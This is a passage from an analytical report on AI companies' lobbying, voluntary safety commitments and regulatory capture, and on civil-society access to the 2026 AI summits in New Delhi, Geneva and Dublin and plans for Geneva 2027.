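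In 2025 companies' main demand was federal pre-emption, a national law that overrides state laws. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. During the debate, *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, warned campaigners that defeating the moratorium would not be enough if weak regulation followed. It called for bans on the worst abuses, testing before and during use, limits on data collection, and stronger competition law. Leading the Future began arguing the industry's side in August.

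*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 249 instances of what it classed as mechanisms of capture in news articles published around major international AI events. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares these methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries.

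This is good evidence of which arguments were in circulation, but showing "capture" requires more. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, each instance would need evidence that a company intentionally shifted policy away from the public interest, which news articles seldom contain. Journalists also tend to write about conflict, so they may report a complaint about red tape more readily than a routine meeting where a company agreed to a rule.

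The companies' message changed partly in emphasis. Witnesses at the 2023 Senate hearings had already talked about beating China, and Wei and colleagues' experts were hearing about an "AI arms race" by early 2024. Companies probably emphasized this argument more in 2025 because the new administration wanted to hear it, as the vice-president's speech in Paris suggested.

In 2026 the companies' message split. Leaders of several companies publicly supported slowing AI development, while Brockman's donations were helping to fund a network that wanted less regulation. Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that rivals could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption. The Associated Press reported in September that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, arguing that the leaders'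 public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

The White House also reached a voluntary safety accord, which POGO calls the "Super Intelligence accord", with six American companies. Safety was back on the agenda of an administration that had shown little interest in it a year earlier. But like the Seoul commitments, the accord did not legally require the companies to keep their promises.

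### How safety research can be used against binding rules

Voluntary promises can also weaken the case for a law. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that techniques companies present as protective can also reduce the burden of regulation on those companies. Some techniques help a company avoid being covered by existing laws. For example, a company that trains a model on synthetic data can argue that privacy law does not apply because the data describe no real person. Other techniques influence future laws.

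Their example of the second kind is the testing of AI models for dangerous abilities, and it has four steps:

1. A company adopts an "if-then" policy, under which it will add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability.
2. It presents the tests as rigorous. Anthropic has described its tests as providing "strong evidence", and OpenAI has called its own "science-backed".
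3. When officials consider binding rules, the company emphasises how new this science is. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that methods of evaluating risk were "nascent" and that officials should help them mature. In 2024 Amodei wrote about SB 1047 that the newness of the field was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".
4. Government institutes and universities then work on better tests, sometimes with company money. Their involvement makes the voluntary policy look more credible, while binding rules wait for the science to mature.

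A company can be honest in both steps two and three, because a test may give strong evidence about one ability, such as writing malicious software, while the field as a whole is immature. The company is inconsistent when it treats its tests as good enough to justify releasing a model but too uncertain for a regulator to rely on. Yew and Judge argue that officials should also ask what the company gains from the techniques, but they do not claim that the techniques fail to protect anyone.

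Anthropic, however, doesn't fit Yew and Judge's account well. In the letter where he warned against prescriptive law, Amodei also told California's governor that the amended SB 1047 would probably do more good than harm. He listed among its benefits the pressure it would put on companies to develop the science of reducing risk. Amodei was using the immaturity of that science to argue for a flexible law rather than no law. OpenAI's opposition to the same bill fits the account better.

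The link between a company's request and the legal text is clearer for open-source AI. In 2021, Google asked the European Commission to keep open-source software outside the AI Act, arguing that such software mattered for innovation, and the final Act exempts many free and open-source systems. But researchers and non-profit developers also wanted an exemption, so Google may have added little to the pressure for it.

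### OpenAI's public vocabulary

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied how OpenAI's language had developed, using 424 articles from its website and 30 research publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. They chose the publications for containing some form of the word "ethics", so the website articles are the better guide to what OpenAI usually wrote.

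Only 16 of the 424 articles, or 3.8 per cent, used "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. Such words appeared most densely in an announcement about a new compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included one. The table shows how often selected terms appeared on the website. The 2025 figures stop in July.

| Term | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
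| Safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Governance | 1 | 0 | 33 | 18 | 5 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

OpenAI prefers to discuss its responsibilities in terms of safety and risk. Wilfley and colleagues argue that this vocabulary favours technical and compliance staff over social scientists and affected communities. They found that 31 of 180 OpenAI publications (17 per cent) used some form of the word "ethics", and that two of the three that used it most had outside co-authors. OpenAI therefore used the word more often when writing for or with academics.

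Some of their other conclusions are less secure. They write that OpenAI increasingly omits the vocabulary of ethics, but the word "ethics" never appeared on its website before 2019, and its use peaked in 2024. Counts of single words can also mislead. Mentions of "policy" reached 143 in 2017 because the word is a technical term for the strategy a trained system follows. The annual totals also depend on how much OpenAI published each year. The study's charge of "ethics washing" requires evidence about conduct, which a word count cannot provide.

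The counts still help track the company's message. In 2025, OpenAI was asking the government for federal law to override state laws, yet "safety" appeared on its website 322 times in the first seven months of that year. The company seems to have used the language of competition alongside that of safety, perhaps for different audiences.

### Whether companies believe their warnings

The simplest explanation for AI companies' warnings of danger is that their leaders believe them. Altman was predicting disaster in 2015, before OpenAI had anything to sell. Employees have also raised alarms, even though they seldom gain from embarrassing their employer. The lawsuit over slowing down also shows that such statements can be expensive for a company.

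Support for binding rules is better evidence of sincere concern about safety than warnings are, but it can have several motives. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study disagreed about why companies sometimes back regulation. One thought some companies sincerely put public safety first. Another said large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors bear the same costs. Wei and colleagues also cite reporting that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private.

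Anthropic's support for SB 53 in 2025 fits both the sincere and the self-interested explanation. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed and said the bill would formalise what leading developers were already doing. A company that feared catastrophe would want such a law, but so would one that wanted its rivals to meet the same requirements. Support for a rule that burdened Anthropic more than its competitors would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

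Sincerity would not make companies good judges of what to do. A chief executive can honestly believe both that AI may kill everyone and that the world is safer if their own company develops advanced AI first. The executive's opinion then matches the company's commercial interest, and outsiders cannot separate the two. Ball proposes using such interests rather than removing them. Government-authorised private bodies would certify developers who volunteered, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Certification would then have commercial value even to a company that did not believe in the danger, but people harmed by such misuse would lose a chance of compensation from the developer.

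### The statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The non-profit had also organised the 2023 statement on extinction, which Amodei signed. The new statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticise the company's February 2026 decision to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally if necessary.

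The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Such a mixed group is unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. A signatory who wants a halt may think the company reckless, while one who wants faster progress may think it merely hypocritical.

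Anthropic has long answered this kind of criticism by arguing that powerful AI is probably coming anyway, and that it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to those who care less. The Midas Project, Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute all gave Anthropic their highest score, so it can reasonably claim to be more careful than its rivals, at least on paper. But the top marks were a B-minus and 34 per cent, and being the safest company in the industry doesn't necessarily mean being safe.

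The argument about staying at the frontier also needs a limit, because without one it would justify building almost anything a competitor might build. The commitments to pause had provided that limit. Anthropic could fairly say that stopping alone achieves little while others continue, which would explain Amodei's interest in talks between competitors. But without those commitments, outsiders have less to check the company against than they had before February.

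The dispute is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety non-profits mainly repeat what companies want to hear. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety relied on company leaders to draw attention to its warning. Three years later it used the same method, a short text with well-known signatories, against Anthropic, the company that had done most to present itself as safe, shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public.

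### Did the optimistic message persuade the public?

By late 2026, companies had not convinced most Americans that faster AI development was in their interest. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64 per cent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent said too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival.

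AI data centres were unpopular too. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed having them in their area, mainly because of concerns about the environment and their quality of life. Stan reported that in November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

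The super PACs' own advertising suggests that they did not expect enthusiasm for AI to win votes. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, reviewed more than 300 online video campaigns. In one, a Democrat in Utah was described as having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, while in another a Republican in Texas was called a "MAGA warrior". Both appealed to party loyalty rather than to enthusiasm for AI.

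The polls do not show that the warnings about catastrophe persuaded people instead. Someone who fears for their job or their electricity bill may tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without having thought about extinction. The polls also cannot show what people would have believed without the companies' campaigns, and opinion of AI might have been even worse. Attitudes also differed by region in a 32-country Ipsos survey, with people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and Europeans and North Americans more nervous.

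## New Delhi, Geneva and Dublin in 2026

In February 2026 India hosted the next summit in the Bletchley series and opened it to the general public. It was the first held in what campaigners often call the global majority, the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America where most people live. In July the UN gave civil-society groups a formal place in its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. In October the Irish government held a separate, invitation-only summit in Dublin, where companies did most of the talking. The three meetings had different purposes, which limits comparison, but each left some record of who could attend, who could speak and who wrote the conclusions.

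### New Delhi

Earlier summits in the series were open only to invited guests. Alanoca and Okolo report that recorded attendance was 600,000 in New Delhi, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris. Attendance that high mostly reflects public curiosity, and the figure doesn't show how many visitors spoke to a delegate.

Organisations could also get involved before the summit. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes expert engagement groups, working groups whose conclusions the Indian government put online, and officially accredited events hosted by other organisations. Some civil-society sessions were part of the main programme, and others were satellite events.

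One of the recognised pre-summit events took place in Geneva on 8 December 2025. Komaitis and Hickock (2025) report in *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India* that participants thought AI governance was at a disadvantage because internet governance had had decades to work out how to include non-state groups. Participants also said that ministries of health, agriculture and education were often missing from global talks, although AI's most tangible effects were in their fields. They argued that a country without computing power or technical staff could send a delegate and still have no influence. The event was early enough to be useful, but Komaitis and Hickock do not say which Indian officials received these points or what they did with them.

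The organisers of that event also ran the larger Multistakeholder Convening on AI Governance in New Delhi, which brought together over 400 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments. Alanoca and Okolo mention three more parallel forums: PAIRS, which had begun in Paris, the Global South AI Research Colloquium and AI Safety Connect. They think such events have become more established venues for people who work on AI ethics and AI safety as the official summits have narrowed. Safety specialists, who had taken part in the official summit at Bletchley in 2023, now relied on side events, as many ethics campaigners had that year.

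The organisers did not let civil society attend on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to an audience that included heads of state and senior executives. Hickok and colleagues write that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted", which explains why the government could withdraw access for a day.

Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, welcomed the summit's openness but pointed out this contradiction. She also objected to the dates, which coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan and so kept some people away. She spoke on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room for the last session of the last day.

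Karen Hao, a journalist on the same panel, warned that companies were gaining control over the meaning of words such as "sovereignty" and "regulation". For example, a government might announce a "sovereign" AI that runs on a foreign company's closed system, which its officials cannot inspect. Alanoca and Okolo add that dubious claims go unchallenged when civil society is absent. They cite Sam Altman, who defended AI's energy use at the summit by saying that training a human also takes a lot of energy. Critics, including Alanoca and Okolo, challenged that remark afterwards, but the ministers who heard it may never have read the replies.

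The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, mapped the summit's agenda. According to Alanoca and Okolo's summary of the result, the organisers talked about "democratization" but left little room to discuss who should gain power and money from AI or who should answer for its effects. Such a map can show which subjects had sessions, but the result depends on the categories used. A session on cheaper computing power, for example, could be classed as redistribution or as industrial policy. Alanoca and Okolo report the conclusion but not the categories or counts, so their summary is better evidence of how campaigners read the agenda than of its exact balance.

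More than 90 countries signed the final declaration, including the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris. Hickok and colleagues say it was widely welcomed for its emphasis on wider access to AI resources and on innovation that suits local needs. But it did not address human rights or create any way to track the voluntary commitments. Hickok and colleagues credit wider participation with helping to bring equity and inclusion into the summits. That is plausible, though India had its own reasons to want those subjects in the text. Rights and tracking are a better test of influence because campaigners wanted them and governments had reasons to avoid them, and the campaigners failed to secure either. Similarly, in 1993 governments took up Latin American groups' proposal for a UN official but avoided their demand for prosecutions.

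A clause-by-clause comparison of the working groups' published conclusions with the declaration could give a firmer answer. For now, much of the detailed evidence comes from people with a stake in the subject. Hickok and two of her co-authors help run the project behind the 400-person convening, and one of its two lead organisations, the Global Network Initiative, brings together technology companies, rights groups and academics. The complaint Hickok and her co-authors make about the closed day is still credible, because Nelson made the same point independently.

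### The leaders' lunch at Évian

Company executives had better access to heads of government that summer. France hosted the G7 summit at Évian from 15 to 17 June and invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta, Mistral AI and several start-ups. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) calls this unprecedented. Leaders met the executives over a working lunch to discuss regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. Tanner and colleagues name no union or charity among the guests.

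At the lunch, the executives could answer a president's doubts about regulation on the spot, the kind of opportunity that civil-society groups in New Delhi had lost on the day Modi spoke. This does not prove that the leaders did what the executives wanted. The G7's most specific AI commitments concerned children, and included designing products to be safe from the start and adapting chatbots to a user's age, both of which require work from companies.

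On 2 July the president of Rwanda, the head of Salesforce and the head of the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission, which gave some executives a more lasting role. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and government, leaders of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. Its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. That is a good cause, and companies that build networks and data centres can help with it, but they also have an interest in how governments choose to connect those people.

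### The UN's Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue by consensus. More than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states came to Geneva for its first session on 6 and 7 July, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026).

Non-state groups could take part before and during the session. Six months of consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions. At the session itself, companies, civil society, academics and technical specialists joined governments for plenaries on AI's opportunities, unequal access to AI, safety, and human rights and oversight. The high-level governmental segment also included a plenary for all these groups, where campaigners could address ministers from the official platform. The two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, then wrote the summary.

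In the submissions, governments were the only group to put first priority on capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI. Most other groups put safety first, and also rated transparency, accountability and human oversight highly. This is some evidence against the idea that safety is mainly a corporate concern, though the submissions were voluntary and respondents may have meant different things by "safety".

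The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network founded in 1990 with 73 member organisations, gave one of the speeches on the second day. Its representative, Raman Jit Singh Chima, admitted to feeling "a bit uneasy" about the exercise. In *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), he rejected the idea that AI governance starts from a blank slate. He said governments were under pressure to design institutions for AI before they had finished working out how to govern the internet. He wanted them to learn from the processes that came out of the World Summit on the Information Society, where progress had depended on governments working with civil society, companies and technical experts. He also insisted that the development of AI is not inevitable, contradicting an assumption that industry witnesses had often repeated in the US Senate.

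The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) pursued more specific aims in other sessions that week. Its *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum* (2026) lists regulation to hold companies accountable on human rights and an end to officials imposing decisions on communities without involving them. A coalition that includes APC also presented feminist principles for AI governance, as part of a wider effort to build gender equality into every digital process.

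The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes it as a guide to what participants agreed on and where gaps remained. The co-chairs argued that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone". Chima had made a similar argument, but UN diplomats already had reason to value a UN forum, so the similarity doesn't show that APC influenced them.

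Child protection was a prominent theme in the summary. Campaigners had pressed for it, but so had nearly everyone else. The G7 had adopted a declaration on children three weeks before the Geneva meeting, where the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge. Showing that any one group got the subject into the summary would require much more detailed evidence.

Human rights divided the governments. A commentary on EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement from the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, or in those from Japan and Türkiye. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to international human rights law. The commentary considered access to the technology a more promising subject for actual commitments. Campaigners who want rights at the centre of AI governance therefore have to persuade governments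 as well as companies, including some that speak for much of the global majority.

The UN was more open in Geneva than at many of its earlier conferences, but governments also had less to protect, because the main product was a summary by the co-chairs. The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, is likely to be a harder test of that openness, because its co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priorities. If governments negotiate these in private, the groups that spoke in Geneva may be excluded again. The General Assembly has authorised only this one further session so far, according to participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues.

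### The proposed Citizens' Track

All the routes into the Dialogue suited organisations with staff who could write a submission or fly to Geneva. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to give other people a way in. Connected by Data, which organised the 2023 People's Panel, runs its secretariat for now, and about 30 supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, PAIRS and groups in India, Uganda and Latin America. The campaign launched a white paper in Geneva in July. Its goals suggest a process with five steps:

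1. The campaign writes a toolkit for running community assemblies on AI. It held workshops on the design in September, online and in San Francisco, with another planned in Washington.
2. Communities hold their own assemblies, where people discuss how AI affects them.
3. Local decision-makers use the results, for example when a council considers buying an AI system.
4. Organisers bring the experiences of different communities together, and citizens deliberate at a global level.
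5. The conclusions go to the UN Dialogue as part of its regular work.

The second and third steps could be worthwhile even if the UN took no interest, because a council can act on what its residents say. The fourth is harder because someone has to turn local records into a proposal that a diplomat can use. If assemblies in Kampala, Delhi and Morecambe all heard from people who cannot find out why a computer refused them a benefit, the proposal might be a right to an explanation. But the Kampala assembly might care more about people who never got into the database, and a neat global summary could leave out that concern. Whoever writes the summary would have a good deal of power, as would whoever chooses the participants for the global stage. A mini-public chosen by lottery would reduce the risk that the usual organisations fill the seats, but community assemblies open to anyone would not.

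The last step depends on the UN. The People's Panel produced sensible recommendations that nobody was obliged to answer, and a global version could have the same problem on a larger scale. On 31 July, the campaign sent the UN practical recommendations for the next Dialogue, more than nine months before the New York session, which is much better timing than the panel had. The next co-chairs could help most by promising a written reply that lists which of the citizens' proposals governments took up and explains why they left out the rest.

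### Dublin

The Irish government scheduled its International AI Summit for 14 October as part of its presidency of the Council of the EU, the body that represents member states. The theme was "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness". In a press release from the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2026), the minister for AI, Niamh Smyth, called the summit a platform to showcase Ireland's ambition and leadership. The department expected about 1,500 guests, all by invitation.

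Several bodies asked for a broader programme in good time:

- On 17 April the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) asked the department to include human rights experts as speakers and offered to suggest names, in IHREC's *Letter to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment* (2026). The commission is an independent public body with a formal role under the EU's AI Act, so it is not part of civil society.
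- On 15 June its director wrote again because nobody had replied (Malone (2026), in *Human rights and Equality Considerations in the International AI Summit 2026 Programme*).
- On 16 July the Financial Services Union (2026) complained that employees, whose jobs were at risk, had no voice in the planned discussion of AI at work.
- On 4 September the Communications Workers' Union (CWU) was still telling its members, in CWU's *GSG 26-26 Workers’ AI Counter Summit* (2026), that the summit included no worker representatives.

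By 9 October the unions had won a small but real change to the official programme. A CWU representative was to share a ten-minute slot called "The Changing World of Work" with the employers' group Technology Ireland. Carolan (2026), in *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland’s Big AI Branding Bash*, reports that the organisers added the speaker after Irish lawmakers challenged the minister at a committee hearing. The order of events suggests that the unions' public complaints had the most effect once members of parliament repeated them directly to a minister. The commission had written early and politely, but human rights experts still got no slot.

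Carolan also reported an analysis of the whole agenda, with the following result:

| Speakers | Slots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and business groups | 37 | 82% |
| Irish prime minister and other ministers | 4 | 9% |
| European Commissioners | 3 | 7% |
| Trade unions | 1 | 2% |
| Other civil-society organisations | 0 | 0% |
| Academics | 0 | 0% |

Of the 38 slots not given to politicians, 37 went to business. The health panel consisted of three large drug companies and an Irish firm that uses AI to find new ingredients. It included no health authority or patient representative. Academics were also absent, which is odd because the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *International AI Summit* lists them among the people the event would bring together.

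The count is good evidence of whose opinions the organisers wanted the audience to hear, and anyone can check it against the published agenda. It is also more informative than a guest list like Bletchley's.

The count is of slots, however, so a minister's opening address counts the same as half of a ten-minute conversation. It apparently leaves out people who chaired sessions, such as the former European Commissioner Mairead McGuinness, who asked executives from Siemens, Zalando and Ericsson what kind of regulation Europe should have. It also doesn't cover what anyone said, and companies' views may differ. Mistral and Google are rivals, and a drug company may want different rules from either of them. The count covers only one day. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU also had a separate *AI in Science Summit 2026 (AIS26)* in Dublin on 15 and 16 October, co-ordinated by University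 College Dublin and the research funder Research Ireland. Academics therefore had their own official event, but it began the day after the ministers and technology executives met.

What counts as a fair share of slots for business depends on the purpose of the event. A share of 82 per cent would be normal at a trade fair, and several attendees told Carolan that they saw the summit as an exercise in national branding. But the government spent at least €341,000 of public money on it and used it to launch the Dublin Declaration, described as a vision for "trusted, safe and sovereign AI". Ireland was also chairing the final talks on the Digital Omnibus at the time. Officials from across the EU heard from dozens of companies affected by those talks and from hardly anyone else. The agenda can't show whether that changed anyone's position on the Omnibus.

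The Irish government also had its own reasons to please technology companies. Carolan notes that Microsoft and Apple alone paid about 40 per cent of the country's corporate tax in the previous year. A government that depends so heavily on two taxpayers may give their industry a favourable platform without any lobbying, so the agenda may not be a case of capture.

### The Workers' AI Counter Summit

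The CWU's branch for technology workers held its own meeting at the union's Dublin headquarters on 10 and 11 October. The meeting's slogan was "Workers Against Slopaganda", and the union called it a counterweight to "wild claims and hype-manufacturing", according to Irish Tech News' *Workers Against Slopaganda, Workers’ AI Counter-Summit*. John Bohan, one of the organisers, told Carolan that debate about AI heavily favoured corporate interests.

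The union and its branch described the event a little differently. The union told members in a circular that the event was meant to let people who work with AI discuss it and be heard, not to oppose technology. DATA-CWU's *AI Counter Summit* (2026) also says the event was not a blanket rejection of technology, but that it was meant to make room for "refusal" of products that go against workers' social interests. These positions are compatible, since a union can accept software that helps with translation and refuse software that scores how fast people type. The tone may differ because the national union has to bargain with employers, while the branch wanted to recruit critics.

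Workers, researchers and artists could propose talks, workshops, films or music for the programme. The organisers wanted to discuss who decides how workplaces adopt AI, what part collective bargaining should play, and what kinds of technology workers want. Speakers included Abeba Birhane, who led the 2026 study of capture in news coverage and planned to talk about the workers who label data for AI systems. Alanoca and Okolo write that Birhane was censored as a speaker at the ITU's 2025 AI for Good summit, where almost half the speakers came from technology companies. Sonia Fereidooni, a union member and doctoral student, was to discuss the campaign to unionise Google DeepMind. The digital-rights group ARTICLE 19, Oxfam and SOMO, which investigates multinational companies, also took part.

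The best-documented result so far is publicity. *In Dublin, tech workers raise concerns about AI* (Rubin, 2026) covered the meeting for American public radio five days after the official summit. Such coverage may help the organisers recruit, but it is weak evidence of influence on the Irish government.

But unions can also influence companies by negotiating agreements with them. The Financial Services Union had already negotiated one with Bank of Ireland on how the bank introduces AI, and unions and banks had agreed on a set of AI principles at the European level. An employer that breaks such an agreement has to answer to the union that signed it. If the counter-summit helped workers elsewhere win similar agreements, it could change companies' conduct even if the text of the Dublin Declaration stayed the same. An evaluator would have to look for that effect in workplaces over the next few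 years.

### Plans for Geneva in 2027

The next summit in the Bletchley series will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. As planning began, Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications co-hosted an online workshop on 6 May 2026 with the team behind the 400-person convening in New Delhi. More than 65 people from civil society, research, business and government worked in five regional groups. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) reports that the Swiss officials came to listen as well as to explain their plans, and that the date, format and scope were still undecided. Before the Bletchley summit, officials had set the objectives first.

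Human rights came up first in every region, but the groups also had their own concerns. African participants objected to companies extracting data from communities without consent, and Latin American participants wanted companies to investigate and address the harm their products could do. The Asian group asked who would follow up on the commitments from New Delhi. The North American group wanted to involve investors, including the World Bank, because they help decide which systems get built.

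The table compares the main practical proposals with what Swiss officials and ministers had said by September.

| Proposal | Swiss position |
|---|---|
| Pay for civil society's travel and help with visas | It is a priority to hear people and companies from the global South |
| Give civil society a formal role in setting the agenda, and explain how its input was used | The summit should be as multistakeholder as possible |
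| Make human rights the framework for commitments | AI should be firmly anchored in human rights |
| Publish a register of commitments, each with a named owner and a deadline, and review progress between summits | The outcomes of the series need more continuity |

The Swiss statements are sympathetic, but they do not commit the organisers to paying for anyone's travel. Travel funding would be a good place to start because it is easy to verify. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of organising the summit at nearly 6 million Swiss francs. At an assumed 4,000 francs each, bringing 100 people to Geneva would cost 400,000 francs, or about 7 per cent of that. Officials could still refuse visas to people whose travel is funded. Alanoca and Okolo also asked for dates that people from different regions can manage, and for civil society to help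 design the agenda so that organisers do not give it the last session in a distant room.

The register would also be cheap, but governments and companies may resist it because, unlike a declaration about inclusive AI, a promise with a named owner and a deadline can visibly fail. Workshop participants suggested borrowing the traffic-light ratings that some groups use to track countries' progress after UN human rights reviews. The Seoul commitments had shown that ratings may not be enough by themselves.

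In August the Swiss government settled part of the summit's agenda. It chose the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: using AI for innovation and social progress, and making its development reliable and responsible. It put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out the plans. Human rights could fit under the second priority, but the motto does not mention them. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for the summit, had been more explicit at the UN in July. Speaking for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, he called for "genuinely multi-stakeholder" processes (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). He also told the UN to set an example in its own practices (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026), and campaigners can hold his own summit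 to the same standard.

Rösti sounded different at home, where he told a forum in Bern in September that the summit's main aim was to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI. The forum was one of a series of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva". According to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026), he expected Swiss business and research to supply most of the innovation, and he associated trust with the state. Civil society had no obvious place in either half of the motto. The Irish government had also talked about trustworthy AI before its summit, where most of the speakers then came from companies.

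The Swiss government has promised that sponsors may not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political results, a commitment missing from the other hosts' published plans. This is a useful safeguard if the government publishes who paid, how much, and who proposed each session. It would not have changed much in Évian, where the executives were invited to lunch and did not need to be sponsors. Limiting the share of speaking slots for business, or requiring every panel to include somebody affected by the technology, would deal more directly with what happened in Dublin.

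Small organisations also have to decide where to spend their time. The UN's New York session ends less than seven weeks before the Geneva summit begins, and the Latin American group at the May workshop described the growing number of overlapping AI processes as a governance problem in itself. The summit series has no permanent secretariat and no open procedure for choosing hosts. The United Arab Emirates and Japan have expressed interest in hosting later summits, so campaigners may soon have to start again with new officials.
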